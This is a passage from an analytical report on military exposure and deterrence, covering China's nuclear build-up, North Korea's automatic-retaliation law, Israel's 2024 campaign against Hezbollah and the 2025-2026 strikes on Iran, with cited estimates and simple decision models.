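These measures don't prove that China has adopted launch on warning. Kristensen and colleagues point out that it could use the same equipment to disperse its forces, or to fire quickly after an attack had landed. Most of its warheads are still in storage. Perhaps 34 were on missiles in January 2026, according to Kristensen (2026), who stresses that this figure is very uncertain. President Xi Jinping has also removed senior officers of the missile force in a corruption investigation, which makes him less likely to give the military control of many warheads in peacetime.

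China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first. If it launched on a false alarm, it would unknowingly break that promise. The United States and Russia have run the risk of launching on a false alarm for decades, and both maintain that being able to launch on warning makes them safer.

### Exposure and other causes of the build-up

China's official explanation only partly supports the idea that exposure caused the build-up. In a November 2025 white paper, the government blamed American missile defence and preparations for nuclear war-fighting, and said it was improving early warning, rapid response and the survivability of its forces. It did not acknowledge the expansion itself.

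Before the silo fields became public, Talmadge (2019) judged in *The US-China Nuclear Relationship* that China was mainly trying to make its force more survivable. She noted that Washington had long resisted accepting that each country was vulnerable to the other. Glaser and Fetter (2016) examined whether the United States should preserve its ability to limit damage by destroying most of China's nuclear force. Chinese experts took Washington's refusal to say whether it accepted mutual vulnerability as a sign that something was badly wrong. They could worry about a disarming strike without imagining a secret American capability.

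But China had lived with a vulnerable force for decades, so vulnerability alone cannot explain why it began building so quickly around 2020. Kristensen and colleagues think its motives included protection against a first strike, missile defence, national prestige, the growth of other countries' arsenals, and a wish for a better balance between silos and mobile launchers.

It is hard to tell whether China has added warheads because of missile defence or because its launchers are exposed. A state that expects its enemy to intercept some of its missiles needs more of them even if every launcher is well hidden. Missile defence alone gives it much less reason to launch quickly, so China's warning satellites and rapid-launch drills are better evidence than its warhead numbers that it fears losing missiles on the ground. Neither motive explains the roughly 100 warheads that Kristensen and colleagues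 assign to regional missiles, or the low-yield weapons that the Pentagon thinks China wants. Both would be more useful for a limited nuclear war in Asia. Exposure was probably one cause of the build-up, but there is little evidence that better American sensing, let alone AI, was the main one.

### North Korea's threat of automatic retaliation

North Korea is much more open than China about what it is building. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, found that Kim Jong Un had announced his main nuclear goals and had since achieved most of them. North Korea still hides its launchers, but it publicizes its weapons and the conditions under which it might use them.

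In September 2022, North Korea's parliament passed a law that gives Kim sole command of the country's nuclear forces. Under the law, North Korea would retaliate automatically, following a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangered the command system. The law also allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons preemptively if it judges that an attack on its leadership is near, even a conventional one.

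Hidden missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch, and the threat of automatic retaliation addresses that weakness. A rival planning to kill Kim would have to destroy the missiles too. But the law does not specify how the launch order would reach the crews. Kim could delegate authority in advance, though that would weaken the sole control he wants, or build something like the Soviet Perimeter system. Either would make a mistake more dangerous, because under the law an attack need only endanger the command system to trigger retaliation. A commander who lost contact with Pyongyang during a conventional war might think such an attack had already happened.

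In June 2025, after Israel killed senior Iranian commanders and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, North Korea's foreign ministry condemned the American attack as a violation of Iran's sovereignty. That September, Kim repeated that he would never give up his nuclear weapons. He had taken this position well before the strikes, and North Korea had added its nuclear policy to its constitution in 2023. The statements suggest that the attacks on Iran confirmed his views, but they are not evidence that he changed his launch plans.

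Automating a nuclear threat may also help an aggressor. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe a survey experiment with members of the British parliament and the general public. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, if they came to Estonia's aid. When Russia had automated the threat, participants found it more credible and were more willing to back down. Such a threat is normally hard to believe because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation, but automation seems to remove a leader's chance to decide against it.

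The experiment concerned coercion by a country with a very large arsenal, so it bears only indirectly on North Korea's law. People already have some reason to expect a government to retaliate after an attack on its leaders, so automation may add less to that threat. A real government would also have to prove to its rival's intelligence agencies that the system existed and that nobody could switch it off, whereas survey participants can accept both as part of the scenario. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says it is increasingly uncertain how far states are adding AI to their nuclear command systems.

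### The case against opacity

Secrecy about weapons can also make a rival build more of its own. Wu checked a claim by an American professor and a Russian general that China had thousands of warheads. China's estimated stock of about 1.8 tonnes of plutonium would be enough for 450 warheads at 4 kg each, and its estimated 16 tonnes of enriched uranium would be enough for 640 at 25 kg each. Allowing for a large reserve of material, he put the real total at 200 to 300 warheads.

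Official and academic forecasts have also varied widely.

| Forecast | Expected Chinese warheads | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1984 | more than 800 by 1994 | about 240 in 2011 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1999 | more than 460 by 2020 | low 200s in 2020 |
| Belfer Center brief | modest growth | about 620 in 2026 |
| Pentagon, 2021 | up to 1,000 by 2030 | about 620 in 2026 |
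| CNAS, 2022 | 620 to 1,250 by 2030 | about 620 in 2026 |
| Pentagon, 2022 | about 1,500 by 2035 | about 620 in 2026 |

The early American forecasts were too high, but the Belfer Center brief was too low. China reached the bottom of CNAS's range for 2030 four years early. The Pentagon has left the figure of 1,500 out of its reports since 2023, but Schwartz and Horowitz still used it in August 2026. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that most analysts now understate China's nuclear capability. The basic reason for such disputes is that American estimates are open to large errors without official Chinese figures, according to *Deterrence with China*, from National Defense University Press.

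Overestimates of China's arsenal can deter an attack, but they can also start an arms race. In the 1970s, foreign governments overestimated China's missiles, which made a first strike look riskier. Today, American officials who expect China to reach nuclear parity can argue on that basis for more American weapons, which would give China another reason to build. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that parity is coming, since even 1,500 Chinese warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile.

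Secrecy can also cause mistakes during a war. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an enemy that sees preparations for a conventional launch might think the launch will be nuclear. The enemy might also destroy nuclear missiles while trying to hit conventional ones. Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack hits its nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War with China* (2016) warns that mismatched perceptions between Washington and Beijing make both war and nuclear use more likely.

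A state that relies on concealment also has trouble knowing whether the concealment still works. Its rival will not reveal what it has found, and years without an attack could mean either that the hiding is good or that the rival does not want to strike. If an enemy destroyed several hidden launchers early in a conventional war, the government could not easily tell whether the enemy had been lucky or could see the rest. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger arsenal might make China's leaders less worried about survival and less likely to overreact. After losing several launchers, they could then take the time to find out which it was.

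## Israel's penetration of Hezbollah, 2024

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon and Syria. Israel had secretly sold them to Hezbollah, a Lebanese political party with its own army that Iran built up and armed. Within ten days Israel had also killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and many of his commanders, and had bombed thousands of sites where the group stored or launched weapons. By then Hezbollah knew that Israel had extensive intelligence on it. It still had missiles that could reach any part of Israel, but it never fired them in large numbers.

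Israel and Hezbollah had been fighting since 8 October 2023, when Hezbollah began firing rockets at northern Israel, the day after Hamas attacked from Gaza. About 60,000 Israelis had left their homes near the border. Until the end of August 2024, attacks by both sides landed on average only three or four kilometres from the border, according to CSIS's *Escalating to War between Israel, Hezbollah, and Iran*.

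### What Israel could see

In its 2006 war with Hezbollah, Israel's air force ran out of pre-vetted targets within a week (The Irish Times, 2024). *As Hezbollah threat loomed, Israel built up its spy agencies* (Goldman, Bergman and colleagues) describes how Israel responded. Unit 8200, its signals intelligence agency, built better tools for intercepting Hezbollah's phones. Drones and a satellite continuously photographed Hezbollah's strongholds so that analysts could spot small changes to a building that might mean a new weapons store. *Behind Israel's Dismantling of Hizbullah* (Mazzetti) reports that Unit 8200 also stole details of the leaders' hideouts and the missile arsenal in 2012. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israel also recruited people to plant listening devices in bunkers.

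Hezbollah's leaders knew their mobile phones were open to surveillance, so they turned to hand-held radios and pagers. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, sold them both through shell companies. The Washington Post (2024) reports that the first of these radios reached Lebanon in 2015 and let Israel eavesdrop for nine years. The pagers came much later and contained explosives but no means of listening or tracking, according to two former Mossad agents in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*. Hezbollah eventually had about 5,000 of the pagers and 16,000 of the radios.

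The explosions, the bombed buildings and the commanders' deaths are public facts. Hezbollah has confirmed some of the details, including that Nasrallah died in its war operations room, according to ABC News' *Hezbollah leader Nasrallah was killed last year inside the war operations room*. The accounts of the nine years of eavesdropping, the 2012 theft and the bugged bunkers come from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters. Some of the sources wanted to frighten Hezbollah, and one former agent told CBS News, "We want them to feel vulnerable." But Israel could hardly have killed so many commanders at their meeting places in two weeks without very good information about where they would be.

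Israel knew less about what Hezbollah intended. In the days after the Hamas attack, Israeli intelligence officials thought Hezbollah was about to launch a major attack too, and prepared to kill Nasrallah in a bunker they had located. American officials doubted this, and President Joe Biden asked the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, not to strike. Netanyahu recalled the jets at the last moment, according to Ynet's *In the heart of Dahieh*. Hezbollah continued its limited rocket fire but did not launch a major attack. As in 1967, Israel could find its enemy's most important targets but could not tell whether the enemy was about to strike.

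### From the pagers to Nasrallah

Israel began escalating in late July 2024, when it killed Fuad Shukr, Nasrallah's top military adviser. On 25 August it detected Hezbollah preparing to retaliate and sent about a hundred aircraft, which destroyed thousands of launch tubes, according to The Washington Institute. Ninety percent of these were short-range systems aimed at northern Israel. The Israeli defence minister, Yoav Gallant, said the raid had also stopped Hezbollah from launching precision missiles, but Nasrallah denied this.

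| Date in September 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 | Israel detonates the pagers |
| 18 | Israel detonates hundreds of the radios |
| 20 | An air strike in Beirut kills Ibrahim Aqil and other senior commanders |
| 23 | Large-scale bombing of launchers and weapons stores begins |
| 24 | An air strike kills Hezbollah's top missile commander, Ibrahim Qabisi |
| 25 | Hezbollah fires one ballistic missile at Tel Aviv |
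| 27 | More than 80 bombs kill Nasrallah and his commander for southern Lebanon |

The pagers and radios killed about 30 people, including two children, and injured around 3,000, according to CBS News. The Washington Post reported that most of the Hezbollah members hit worked behind the front. The air strikes that followed killed more than 1,000 people, many of them civilians.

Estimates of Hezbollah's weapons vary widely. CSIS's *The Coming Conflict with Hezbollah* estimated that Hezbollah had between 120,000 and 200,000 rockets and missiles before the escalation. The Alma Research and Education Center, an Israeli institute, put the number at 75,000, according to The Iran Primer's *Hezbollah-Israel Attacks & Arsenals*. The Israeli military gave the government its own figures in November 2024, which The Jerusalem Post reported in *IDF reveals Hezbollah missile arsenal severely depleted since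 beginning of operations*.

| Israeli military estimate | Before | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range rockets | more than 44,000 | about 10,000 |
| Medium-range rockets | about 5,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Precision-guided missiles | hundreds | fewer than 100 |

These losses include weapons that Hezbollah fired, and no outsider could check the count. Israel also had a reason to report success. In early 2026 Alma put the stock at roughly 25,000, according to i24NEWS's *Hezbollah’s missile arsenal slashed after months of Israeli strikes*. That is more than twice what the Israeli military thought was left in 2024. Hezbollah may have rebuilt, Israel may have destroyed less than it believed, or Alma may count differently.

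### The pressure to use secret access

Israel planned to detonate the pagers at the start of a full-scale war, according to a former Israeli official cited in Axios' *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation* (2024). It used them earlier because it feared that Hezbollah was about to discover the operation. The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised* reports, citing a New York Times investigation, that Israel learned on 11 September that Hezbollah had sent some of the devices to Iran for inspection. Earlier that year, Israel had killed a Hezbollah technician who suspected that the group's radios contained explosives. Netanyahu met his security chiefs on 16 September to decide whether to "use it or lose it", and Israel detonated the pagers the next day.

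A state can lose secret access at any moment and may get little warning. Suppose detonating the pagers would be worth 100 to Israel at the start of a full-scale war but only 60 today, after allowing for the likely retaliation. If that war is certain to come, waiting is better as long as the chance of discovery before then is below 40%. If the chance of war is only even, and the pagers are worth nothing without one, waiting is worth at most 50, so acting today is better even with no risk of discovery. But if fear of heavier retaliation reduces the value of acting today to 20, and war is certain, acting today is better only if the chance of discovery exceeds 80%.

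Israel's behaviour fits the last case best. It held back until discovery seemed close. Officials feared that surviving Hezbollah leaders would respond with a massive missile attack and that Iran might join in, and some senior military officers warned of full-scale escalation.

Israel's pagers would have lost their value if Hezbollah had opened enough of them to find the explosives. The side that sees more can therefore feel pressure to strike even if it doesn't expect an attack. In the earlier calculation, by contrast, a leading state with nothing to gain struck only because it feared the other side would strike first.

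Using one secret also endangered others. Goldman and colleagues report that once the pagers had exploded, Hezbollah worked out that the radios were unsafe too, and Israel rushed to detonate them. That presumably ended whatever eavesdropping the radios still allowed. Intelligence on a leader's location can go out of date even faster. Israel decided to strike Nasrallah after learning that he planned to move to a bunker that would have been harder to hit. The United States also had reason to keep its tracking of Soviet submarines secret, but using it to destroy the submarines would have meant starting a nuclear war.

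The "use it or lose it" account warrants some caution. Axios heard it from an American official relaying Israel's explanation to Washington, and Israel, having told its closest ally almost nothing beforehand, had a motive to say that it had run out of time. Israel was also already preparing to escalate. In August the head of Mossad, David Barnea, wrote to Netanyahu urging a full offensive before the American election in November, when he expected both Biden and Donald Trump to support Israel. Netanyahu approved and began moving forces north from Gaza in September. RUSI's *Israel Gambles on All-Out Confrontation with Hezbollah* gives the risk of discovery a larger role, arguing that it forced Netanyahu to act and led Israel to increase the pressure on Hezbollah. The risk probably explains why Israel acted that week, but given Barnea's letter, an offensive would likely have followed that autumn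 anyway.

### Why Hezbollah held back its missiles

Rasmussen and Said report in *Lebanese militant group has held back* that the Israeli military had told local authorities to expect 4,000 rockets and missiles a day. Hezbollah increased its rocket fire on northern Israel, but its boldest reply before Nasrallah's death was a single missile fired at Tel Aviv. Egypt Independent interpreted that launch as a reminder of the weapons Hezbollah had not yet used. In October, Hezbollah still had precision missiles that it had barely used, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Where Hezbollah stands, and what’s at stake, after battering by Israel*.

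Two Israeli experts thought Hezbollah had lost the people who could order a mass launch. Hilla Haddad-Chmelnik, an engineer who helped develop Israel's Iron Dome air defence system, said in Globes' *Why hasn't Hezbollah bombarded central Israel* that Israel had killed or disabled almost all the commanders of the missile network. This is a poor explanation for the first ten days, because Qabisi was alive until 24 September and Nasrallah until 27 September. The exploding pagers and radios had not cut Hezbollah's communications either, since most messages went by courier or in coded language over landlines.

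This explanation fits October better, though Hezbollah disputes it. Naim Qassem, who succeeded Nasrallah, claimed that the group recovered within ten days and that he worked with its commanders on when to hit Tel Aviv and Haifa, according to Long War Journal's *Naim Qassem explains Hezbollah’s vision for the future in first long-form interview* (2025). He was defending his own record and may have exaggerated. If his claim is broadly true, Hezbollah had some other reason for holding back in the last weeks of the war.

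The destruction of launchers is also only a partial explanation. Israel's August raid hit mostly short-range systems, and in late September Hezbollah probably still had hundreds of guided ballistic missiles. Israel had still not eliminated the long-range weapons deeper in Lebanon by the November ceasefire, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Israel's Victory in Lebanon* (2024).

Hezbollah's crews may have had more reason to worry about being seen. Daniel Byman, who had studied the arsenal, told Rasmussen and Said that the longer-range precision missiles become more visible while crews set them up, which could expose them to an Israeli strike. Preparing to fire was the most dangerous moment, and a missile was probably safer if it stayed hidden, so Hezbollah had a reason to wait. The usual argument about use-it-or-lose-it pressure assumes instead that a state can avoid losing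 a weapon by firing it. Crews would have much less reason to hold back a missile they could launch within minutes.

Hezbollah also had to consider what Israel would do to the rest of Lebanon. Blanford (2025), in *Why Has Hezbollah Remained Silent in Israel’s War against Iran?*, points out that Israel targeted Hezbollah's own assets in 2024 and, unlike in 2006, did not deliberately attack Lebanese infrastructure. Mass missile fire at Tel Aviv could have ended that restraint and lost Hezbollah the support of Lebanese Shia, on which it depends. This makes R, the harm from retaliation in the lagging state's formula, large. Blanford was explaining Hezbollah's inaction in June 2025, when it was weaker, but the group had the same constituency to protect in 2024. Israeli and American officials told Axios that Hezbollah might also hold back for a while because it did not know what else Israel had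 penetrated.

Iran had helped build the arsenal largely to deter attacks on itself. Blanford calls Hezbollah a "one-shot option" because it might never have been able to rearm after a major war. That risk was a reason to save the missiles only if Hezbollah or Iran expected most of them to survive Israeli bombing. Hezbollah members complained to Iranian officers that Tehran had not come to their aid, which is good evidence that Iran was cautious in September. The evidence that Iran forbade Hezbollah to fire is much weaker. On 1 October Iran itself launched around 180 missiles at Israel. An analyst in RUSI's *Hezbollah’s barrage of missiles catches Israel off-guard* (2026) says Hezbollah backed down in 2024 to preserve its stocks, some of which still worried Israel in March 2026.

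The best-supported explanation for the first ten days is that Hezbollah's leaders still hoped to avoid a full-scale war. People familiar with their discussions told Rasmussen and Said at the time that some members wanted to retaliate at once, but the leadership feared an Israeli trap that would make Hezbollah look responsible for a regional war. Nasrallah doubted that Israel would try to kill him, because he thought it did not want an all-out war. Israel encouraged this belief. During the heavy bombing, its announcements focused on weapons stores to make the campaign look limited, according to Ynet's *How Israel's gradual tactics outmaneuvered Hezbollah*. The head of Israel's Operations Directorate, Oded Basiuk, said that Nasrallah did not realise, even on the day he died, that the war was at its height.

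Nasrallah therefore knew that Israel could see his organisation, which made Hezbollah exposed and aware in the terms of the earlier table. But he misjudged what Israel was about to do. He seems to have thought an all-out attack was unlikely, so he had little reason to fire early. After his death it was harder to believe in a limited war, but by then Hezbollah had lost many of the people and launchers it would have needed for a mass attack.

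### A group without nuclear weapons

Hezbollah lost most of its missiles but survived as a party and a ground force. The harm from losing its weapons, L in the formula, was therefore smaller than it would be for a state that relies on a small nuclear arsenal to deter an invasion. Such a state might fire in a situation where Hezbollah waited.

As in 1967, Israel did not have to destroy every weapon. It estimated that Hezbollah still had about 11,000 rockets after two months of heavy fighting. If even one of the remaining precision missiles had carried a nuclear warhead, Netanyahu would have faced a very different choice on 16 September. In June 2024, Nasrallah had warned that no place in Israel would be safe from his missiles and drones. According to The Washington Institute, however, Israeli leaders had by then come to see such threats as a reason to attack. They could take that view because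 the missiles were conventional and they expected to intercept many of them.

Israel also had the advantage of facing a small enemy next door. Chip Usher, a former CIA analyst, told Goldman and colleagues that Israel had a fairly well-defined set of targets, which let it concentrate its effort. Israel could also send commandos into Lebanon and keep drones over the country for years, which would be far harder against a large and distant state such as Iran.

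## Israeli and American strikes on Iran, 2025–2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and Israel and the United States attacked it together on 28 February 2026. Iran is far larger than Lebanon and about 1,000 kilometres from Israel, but Israel found and killed some of Iran's most senior leaders in the first hours of both wars. The first war lasted twelve days. The heaviest fighting in the second, which the United States calls Operation Epic Fury, ended with a ceasefire on 7 April, but American and Iranian forces were still exchanging fire in November. Iran had no nuclear weapons and relied for retaliation on ballistic missiles, many of them stored in tunnels. The two wars therefore test how completely an attacker with excellent intelligence and control of the air can disarm its enemy.

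### The war of June 2025

At 3 a.m. on 13 June, about 70 commandos already inside Iran opened fire with drones and missiles on air-defence batteries and missile launchers. Mossad had recruited them in Iran and neighbouring countries, according to ProPublica, which interviewed ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials. Some wanted revenge on a government that had mistreated them, while others wanted money, a place at a foreign university or medical care for a relative. Truck drivers had unknowingly smuggled in parts for the weapons.

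Israeli pilots had also flown secretly over Iran since 2016 to learn the routes, and in 2024, after Iran twice fired missiles at Israel, Israeli air strikes had destroyed much of Iran's air defence. The officials said the commando raids let Israeli aircraft bomb Iran repeatedly without losing a plane.

The first strikes killed the chief of Iran's armed forces, Mohammad Bagheri, and the head of the Revolutionary Guards, Hossein Salami. The Times of Israel's *Israel targeted top Iranian leaders by hacking, tracing their bodyguards’ phones* also lists among the dead Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' air force and its missiles. Israeli officials told ProPublica that a fake message had summoned military leaders to a meeting in a bunker, where Israeli bombs killed twenty of them. Israeli agents had also worked out which bedrooms nuclear scientists slept in.

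On 16 June Israel located a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council in a bunker 100 feet below a mountain slope in Tehran. The New York Times reported that only the participants knew the time and place, but that Israel had hacked the phones of the bodyguards waiting outside. The strike killed some of the guards, but President Masoud Pezeshkian and the other leaders survived, according to L'Orient Today.

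Israel had the same difficulty with Fordo, a uranium enrichment plant almost 300 feet inside a mountain. Western intelligence agencies had known about Fordo since at least 2009, but Israel had no bomb that could reach it. Israeli planners considered sending commandos to storm the plant, but the head of Mossad thought this was far too risky. American bombers eventually attacked Iran's nuclear sites with 14 of the largest conventional bombs in the world.

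ProPublica's sources said Israel had destroyed around half of Iran's 3,000 ballistic missiles and 80% of its launchers. Iran still began firing missiles at Israel on the evening of the first day, after losing the commander of its missile force, and fired hundreds over the twelve days. It responded to the American bombing with a much smaller missile strike on an American base in Qatar.

Israel's motive in 2025 was mainly preventive. Earlier Israeli governments had planned to bomb Iran's nuclear sites but gave way to American presidents who feared a regional war. Hezbollah also had enough missiles at the time to overwhelm Israel's air defences. By the end of 2024, Israel had greatly weakened Hezbollah and Donald Trump had won the American election, and Israeli officials saw an opportunity to strike. The damage from retaliation, D in the leader's formula, had fallen. Fear that Iran was about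 to fire first seems to have played little part.

### Between the wars

The June war convinced Iran's leaders that Israel could find them. On 17 June Trump announced online that the United States knew exactly where the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, was hiding. Khamenei became more reclusive afterwards, and his compound had a bunker so deep that the lift took more than five minutes to reach it. Iran arrested hundreds of people on suspicion of spying, a crime it often punishes with death.

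Iranian intelligence also investigated how Israel had located officials and scientists, according to Ynet's *The weak link*. But the bodyguards' phones were only one of Israel's sources. Israel had also hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and was still using them in February 2026. A government that knows it is exposed may therefore cut off one source of intelligence and miss another.

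Iran rebuilt damaged sites, sought Russian and Chinese systems to replace lost equipment, and made more missiles. Simone Ledeen, a former Pentagon official, said Iran had fully rebuilt its arsenal by the start of the second war, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*. Early in 2026 the United States assembled a large fleet near Iran, and Trump repeatedly threatened to attack.

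Iran did not fire first, whatever its leaders discussed, although it now knew it was exposed and an attack looked likely. The "use it or lose it" argument implies that it should have been close to doing so. But Iran was still negotiating with the United States over its nuclear programme, and Oman, the mediator, said Iran was willing to make concessions that might avert a war. Firing first would have made war with the United States certain. Iran also had reason to think that many of its missiles would survive in their tunnels, which made L, the loss from waiting and being struck, smaller than the fate of its launchers in June suggests. Waiting also let it add missiles each month. A state whose survival depended on a few exposed nuclear launchers would have had less reason to wait.

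### The killing of Khamenei and Operation Epic Fury

On 28 February 2026, Israeli aircraft fired as many as thirty precision weapons at Khamenei's compound in Tehran, killing him and several senior officials. The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), a reprint from the Financial Times, describes how Israel found him. One hacked camera covered the place where his officials' guards and drivers parked their own cars. Israel used it to learn their working hours, their routes and whom they protected. That morning, hacked cameras and phone networks indicated that officials were on their way to a meeting with Khamenei, and a CIA human source confirmed it.

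The attackers also kept warnings from getting through. Israel disrupted about a dozen mobile phone towers near the compound so that calls to Khamenei's guards got a busy signal, and American cyberattacks interfered with Iran's radars and communications.

Israel and the United States had planned the attack for months and meant to begin at night, but they moved it to the daytime after learning of the meeting, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying The New York Times. They expected Iranian leaders to go underground as soon as war began, and Israel's bombs could not reach either of Khamenei's two bunkers. As with the pagers, the side with better intelligence acted at once because its opportunity would soon disappear. That opportunity determined the hour of the attack, but Trump's dissatisfaction with the nuclear talks was a more important reason for the war.

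Iran retaliated the same day, firing at Israel and at American bases in Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. In March it attacked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. The Irish Times described these attacks as Khamenei's plan to spread the war across the region, which suggests he had left instructions, but either way Iran's missile crews could fire without a living supreme leader.

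| | June 2025 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Israel, joined later by the United States | Both from the first day |
| Leaders killed | Heads of the armed forces, the Guards and the missile force | Khamenei and dozens of officials |
| Iran's missile fire | Hundreds, nearly all at Israel | More than 2,200 by November, across the region |
| Attackers' claim | Half the missiles and 80% of launchers destroyed | Arsenal and production "razed" |
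| Later position | Iran rebuilt its arsenal within eight months | Iran has an estimated 1,500 to 2,500 missiles |

Iran showed restraint towards the United States in 2025, when it could still hope to keep the Americans out of a longer war. In 2026 it attacked American forces in several countries. By killing Khamenei on the first day, the attackers had removed much of Iran's reason to hold back. Hezbollah's leaders had held back their missiles in September 2024 partly because they hoped to avoid a full-scale war, but Iran's surviving leaders could have had no such hope.

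Killing Iran's leaders did not end the war either. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him within nine days. On 17 March Israel killed Ali Larijani, who headed the security council that its June strike had missed, but Iran kept fighting. By July the war had reportedly killed about 1,700 Iranian civilians, according to Business Standard's *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'*.

American forces were easier to find than Iran's missiles because large bases can't move. The US military spread its troops across the region, often to new bases, to make them less vulnerable. According to the Department of War Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), hostile action had killed seven American service members and wounded 417 by the end of June. Iran also struck radars and early-warning systems, and the United States moved some equipment to Israel for safety. Iran had some intelligence too,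 and in the 2025 war it hacked security cameras in Jerusalem to see where its missiles had landed, since Israeli censors kept that off the news.

Both sides say they won. Trump's initial aims included destroying Iran's missile forces and preventing it from ever having a nuclear weapon, according to Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*. *Mission unaccomplished* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, says the United States achieved none of its aims and that the June memorandum to end hostilities recorded an American defeat. The memorandum expired in August without a final deal. On 9 November Trump said that Iran had been "decapitated" and that the war was "militarily, effectively over". Eight days later American jets hit a missile site on Qeshm Island, according to Carlin (2026), in *President Trump Just Set a New Goal for the Iran War*. The Delaware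 Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026) says Trump was reportedly considering another round of extensive strikes.

### What algorithms contributed

The clearest report of AI use in Israel's campaign against Iran concerns a killing in 2020. According to ProPublica, Mossad used AI-enhanced facial recognition to direct a remotely operated machine gun that killed a leading Iranian physicist near his weekend house.

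In its account of 2026, the Irish Times mostly refers to algorithms. These added details to files on Khamenei's guards, building what intelligence officers call a "pattern of life". Israel also analysed billions of data points using social network analysis, a mathematical method, older than today's AI, for finding important people from their connections. In recent years Israel had automated much of the work of tracking individuals, which used to require people to confirm each sighting and discard false ones.

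These tools probably helped Israel most by doing work too large for any team of analysts, such as watching nearly every traffic camera in Tehran for years and comparing the footage with hundreds of other streams of intelligence. Without the algorithms, Israel would have followed fewer people and taken longer to find them. But the algorithms relied on footage that Israel got by hacking the cameras, and Lawfare calls cyber operations a key contributor to Khamenei's death. Israeli doctrine also required two senior officers to independently confirm a target's location.

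In both wars, Israeli pilots used missiles that could hit a target the size of a dining table from more than 1,000 kilometres away, beyond the reach of Iran's air defences. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces moved from long-range weapons to strikes from directly overhead as those defences collapsed (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2026). Recruited agents, hacked networks and control of the air explain most of what Israel and the United States achieved. There is little evidence that AI contributed decisively, though secrecy around current methods may conceal a larger role.

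### The missiles that survived

On 8 April the White House said American forces had struck more than 450 ballistic missile targets and that Iran's arsenal "has been razed". That same month, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) judged that Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) includes both statements, and a March version of the paper (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives two earlier estimates. Unnamed officials disclosed most of the later figures. Small Wars Journal's *Intel Suggests Iran’s Missiles Aren’t Gone* (2026) relays reporting from The New York Times, and World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026) relays reporting from Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal.

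| Date | Who estimated | Iran's missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | General Kenneth McKenzie, US Central Command | More than 3,000 ballistic missiles |
| Early 2026 | A published article | More than 2,000 of medium range |
| April 2026 | DIA | Thousands left, counting attack drones |
| May 2026 | Classified American assessments | About 70% of the pre-war stock left |
| November 2026 | Western intelligence, via Bloomberg | At least 1,700 left |
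| November 2026 | American intelligence, via The Wall Street Journal | 1,500 to 2,500 left |

These figures are hard to reconcile. If Israel destroyed 1,500 missiles in June 2025, Iran had to build about 190 a month to replace them by February 2026, not counting the hundreds it had fired. According to Bloomberg's sources, Iran built roughly 100 a month before the war. Either Israel destroyed fewer missiles than it claimed, Iran built them faster than Western agencies thought, or Iran's stockpile had not fully recovered.

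The estimates for the second war are also inconsistent. Iran had launched more than 2,200 ballistic missiles by November and had at least 1,700 left, a total of at least 3,900. Bloomberg's sources put current production at about 50 a month, so Iran could have made about 425 since February. It must then have started the war with almost 3,500, even if the strikes destroyed none. But Ledeen said that 1,500 missiles would be more than half the estimated pre-war stock, which implies an estimate below 3,000. Middle East Forum's *The Biggest Intelligence Failure of the Iran War* argues that American intelligence undercounted Iran's missiles by more than 1,000 and that American strikes destroyed only about a third. The Forum is an advocacy group, but these figures support its claim of an undercount. Agencies may also have counted different types of missile.

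Such errors matter greatly to anyone planning a disarming strike. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, told The Wall Street Journal that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". Iran keeps its totals secret, uses several manufacturers and stores finished components underground. An attacker could track where Khamenei's guards parked and still not know how many missiles Iran had underground.

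Knowing where a base was did not ensure that the attackers could destroy what it held. American and Israeli strikes collapsed the entrances to underground missile bases, but later satellite pictures showed that Iran had dug out some of the entrances. In May, American intelligence judged that Iran had rebuilt 30 of 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Closing the bases for weeks or months gave the attackers real protection during the war but did not disarm Iran.

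*Iran's Evolving Missile and Drone Threat* (2026), from JINSA, a Washington institute that supports close ties with Israel, had recommended attacking launchers rather than missiles, "the archers, not the arrows". This makes sense when the missiles are conventional. Even if most of the missiles survive, a force with a fifth of its launchers left can fire only a fifth as many at once, which makes them easier to intercept.

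An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state would need far better results. Suppose Iran had put nuclear missiles on just ten of its launchers in June 2025, and Israel had an independent 80% chance of destroying each one, in line with its own claim. Its chance of destroying all ten would have been about 11%. With the earlier figures of 1,000 for the damage from retaliation and 10 for the losses from the strike itself, Israel would have gained from attacking only if the prize were worth at least about 8,400. The two wars are good evidence that an attacker can kill a non-nuclear state's leaders and suppress much of its fire, but they are no evidence that it could find and destroy every weapon.

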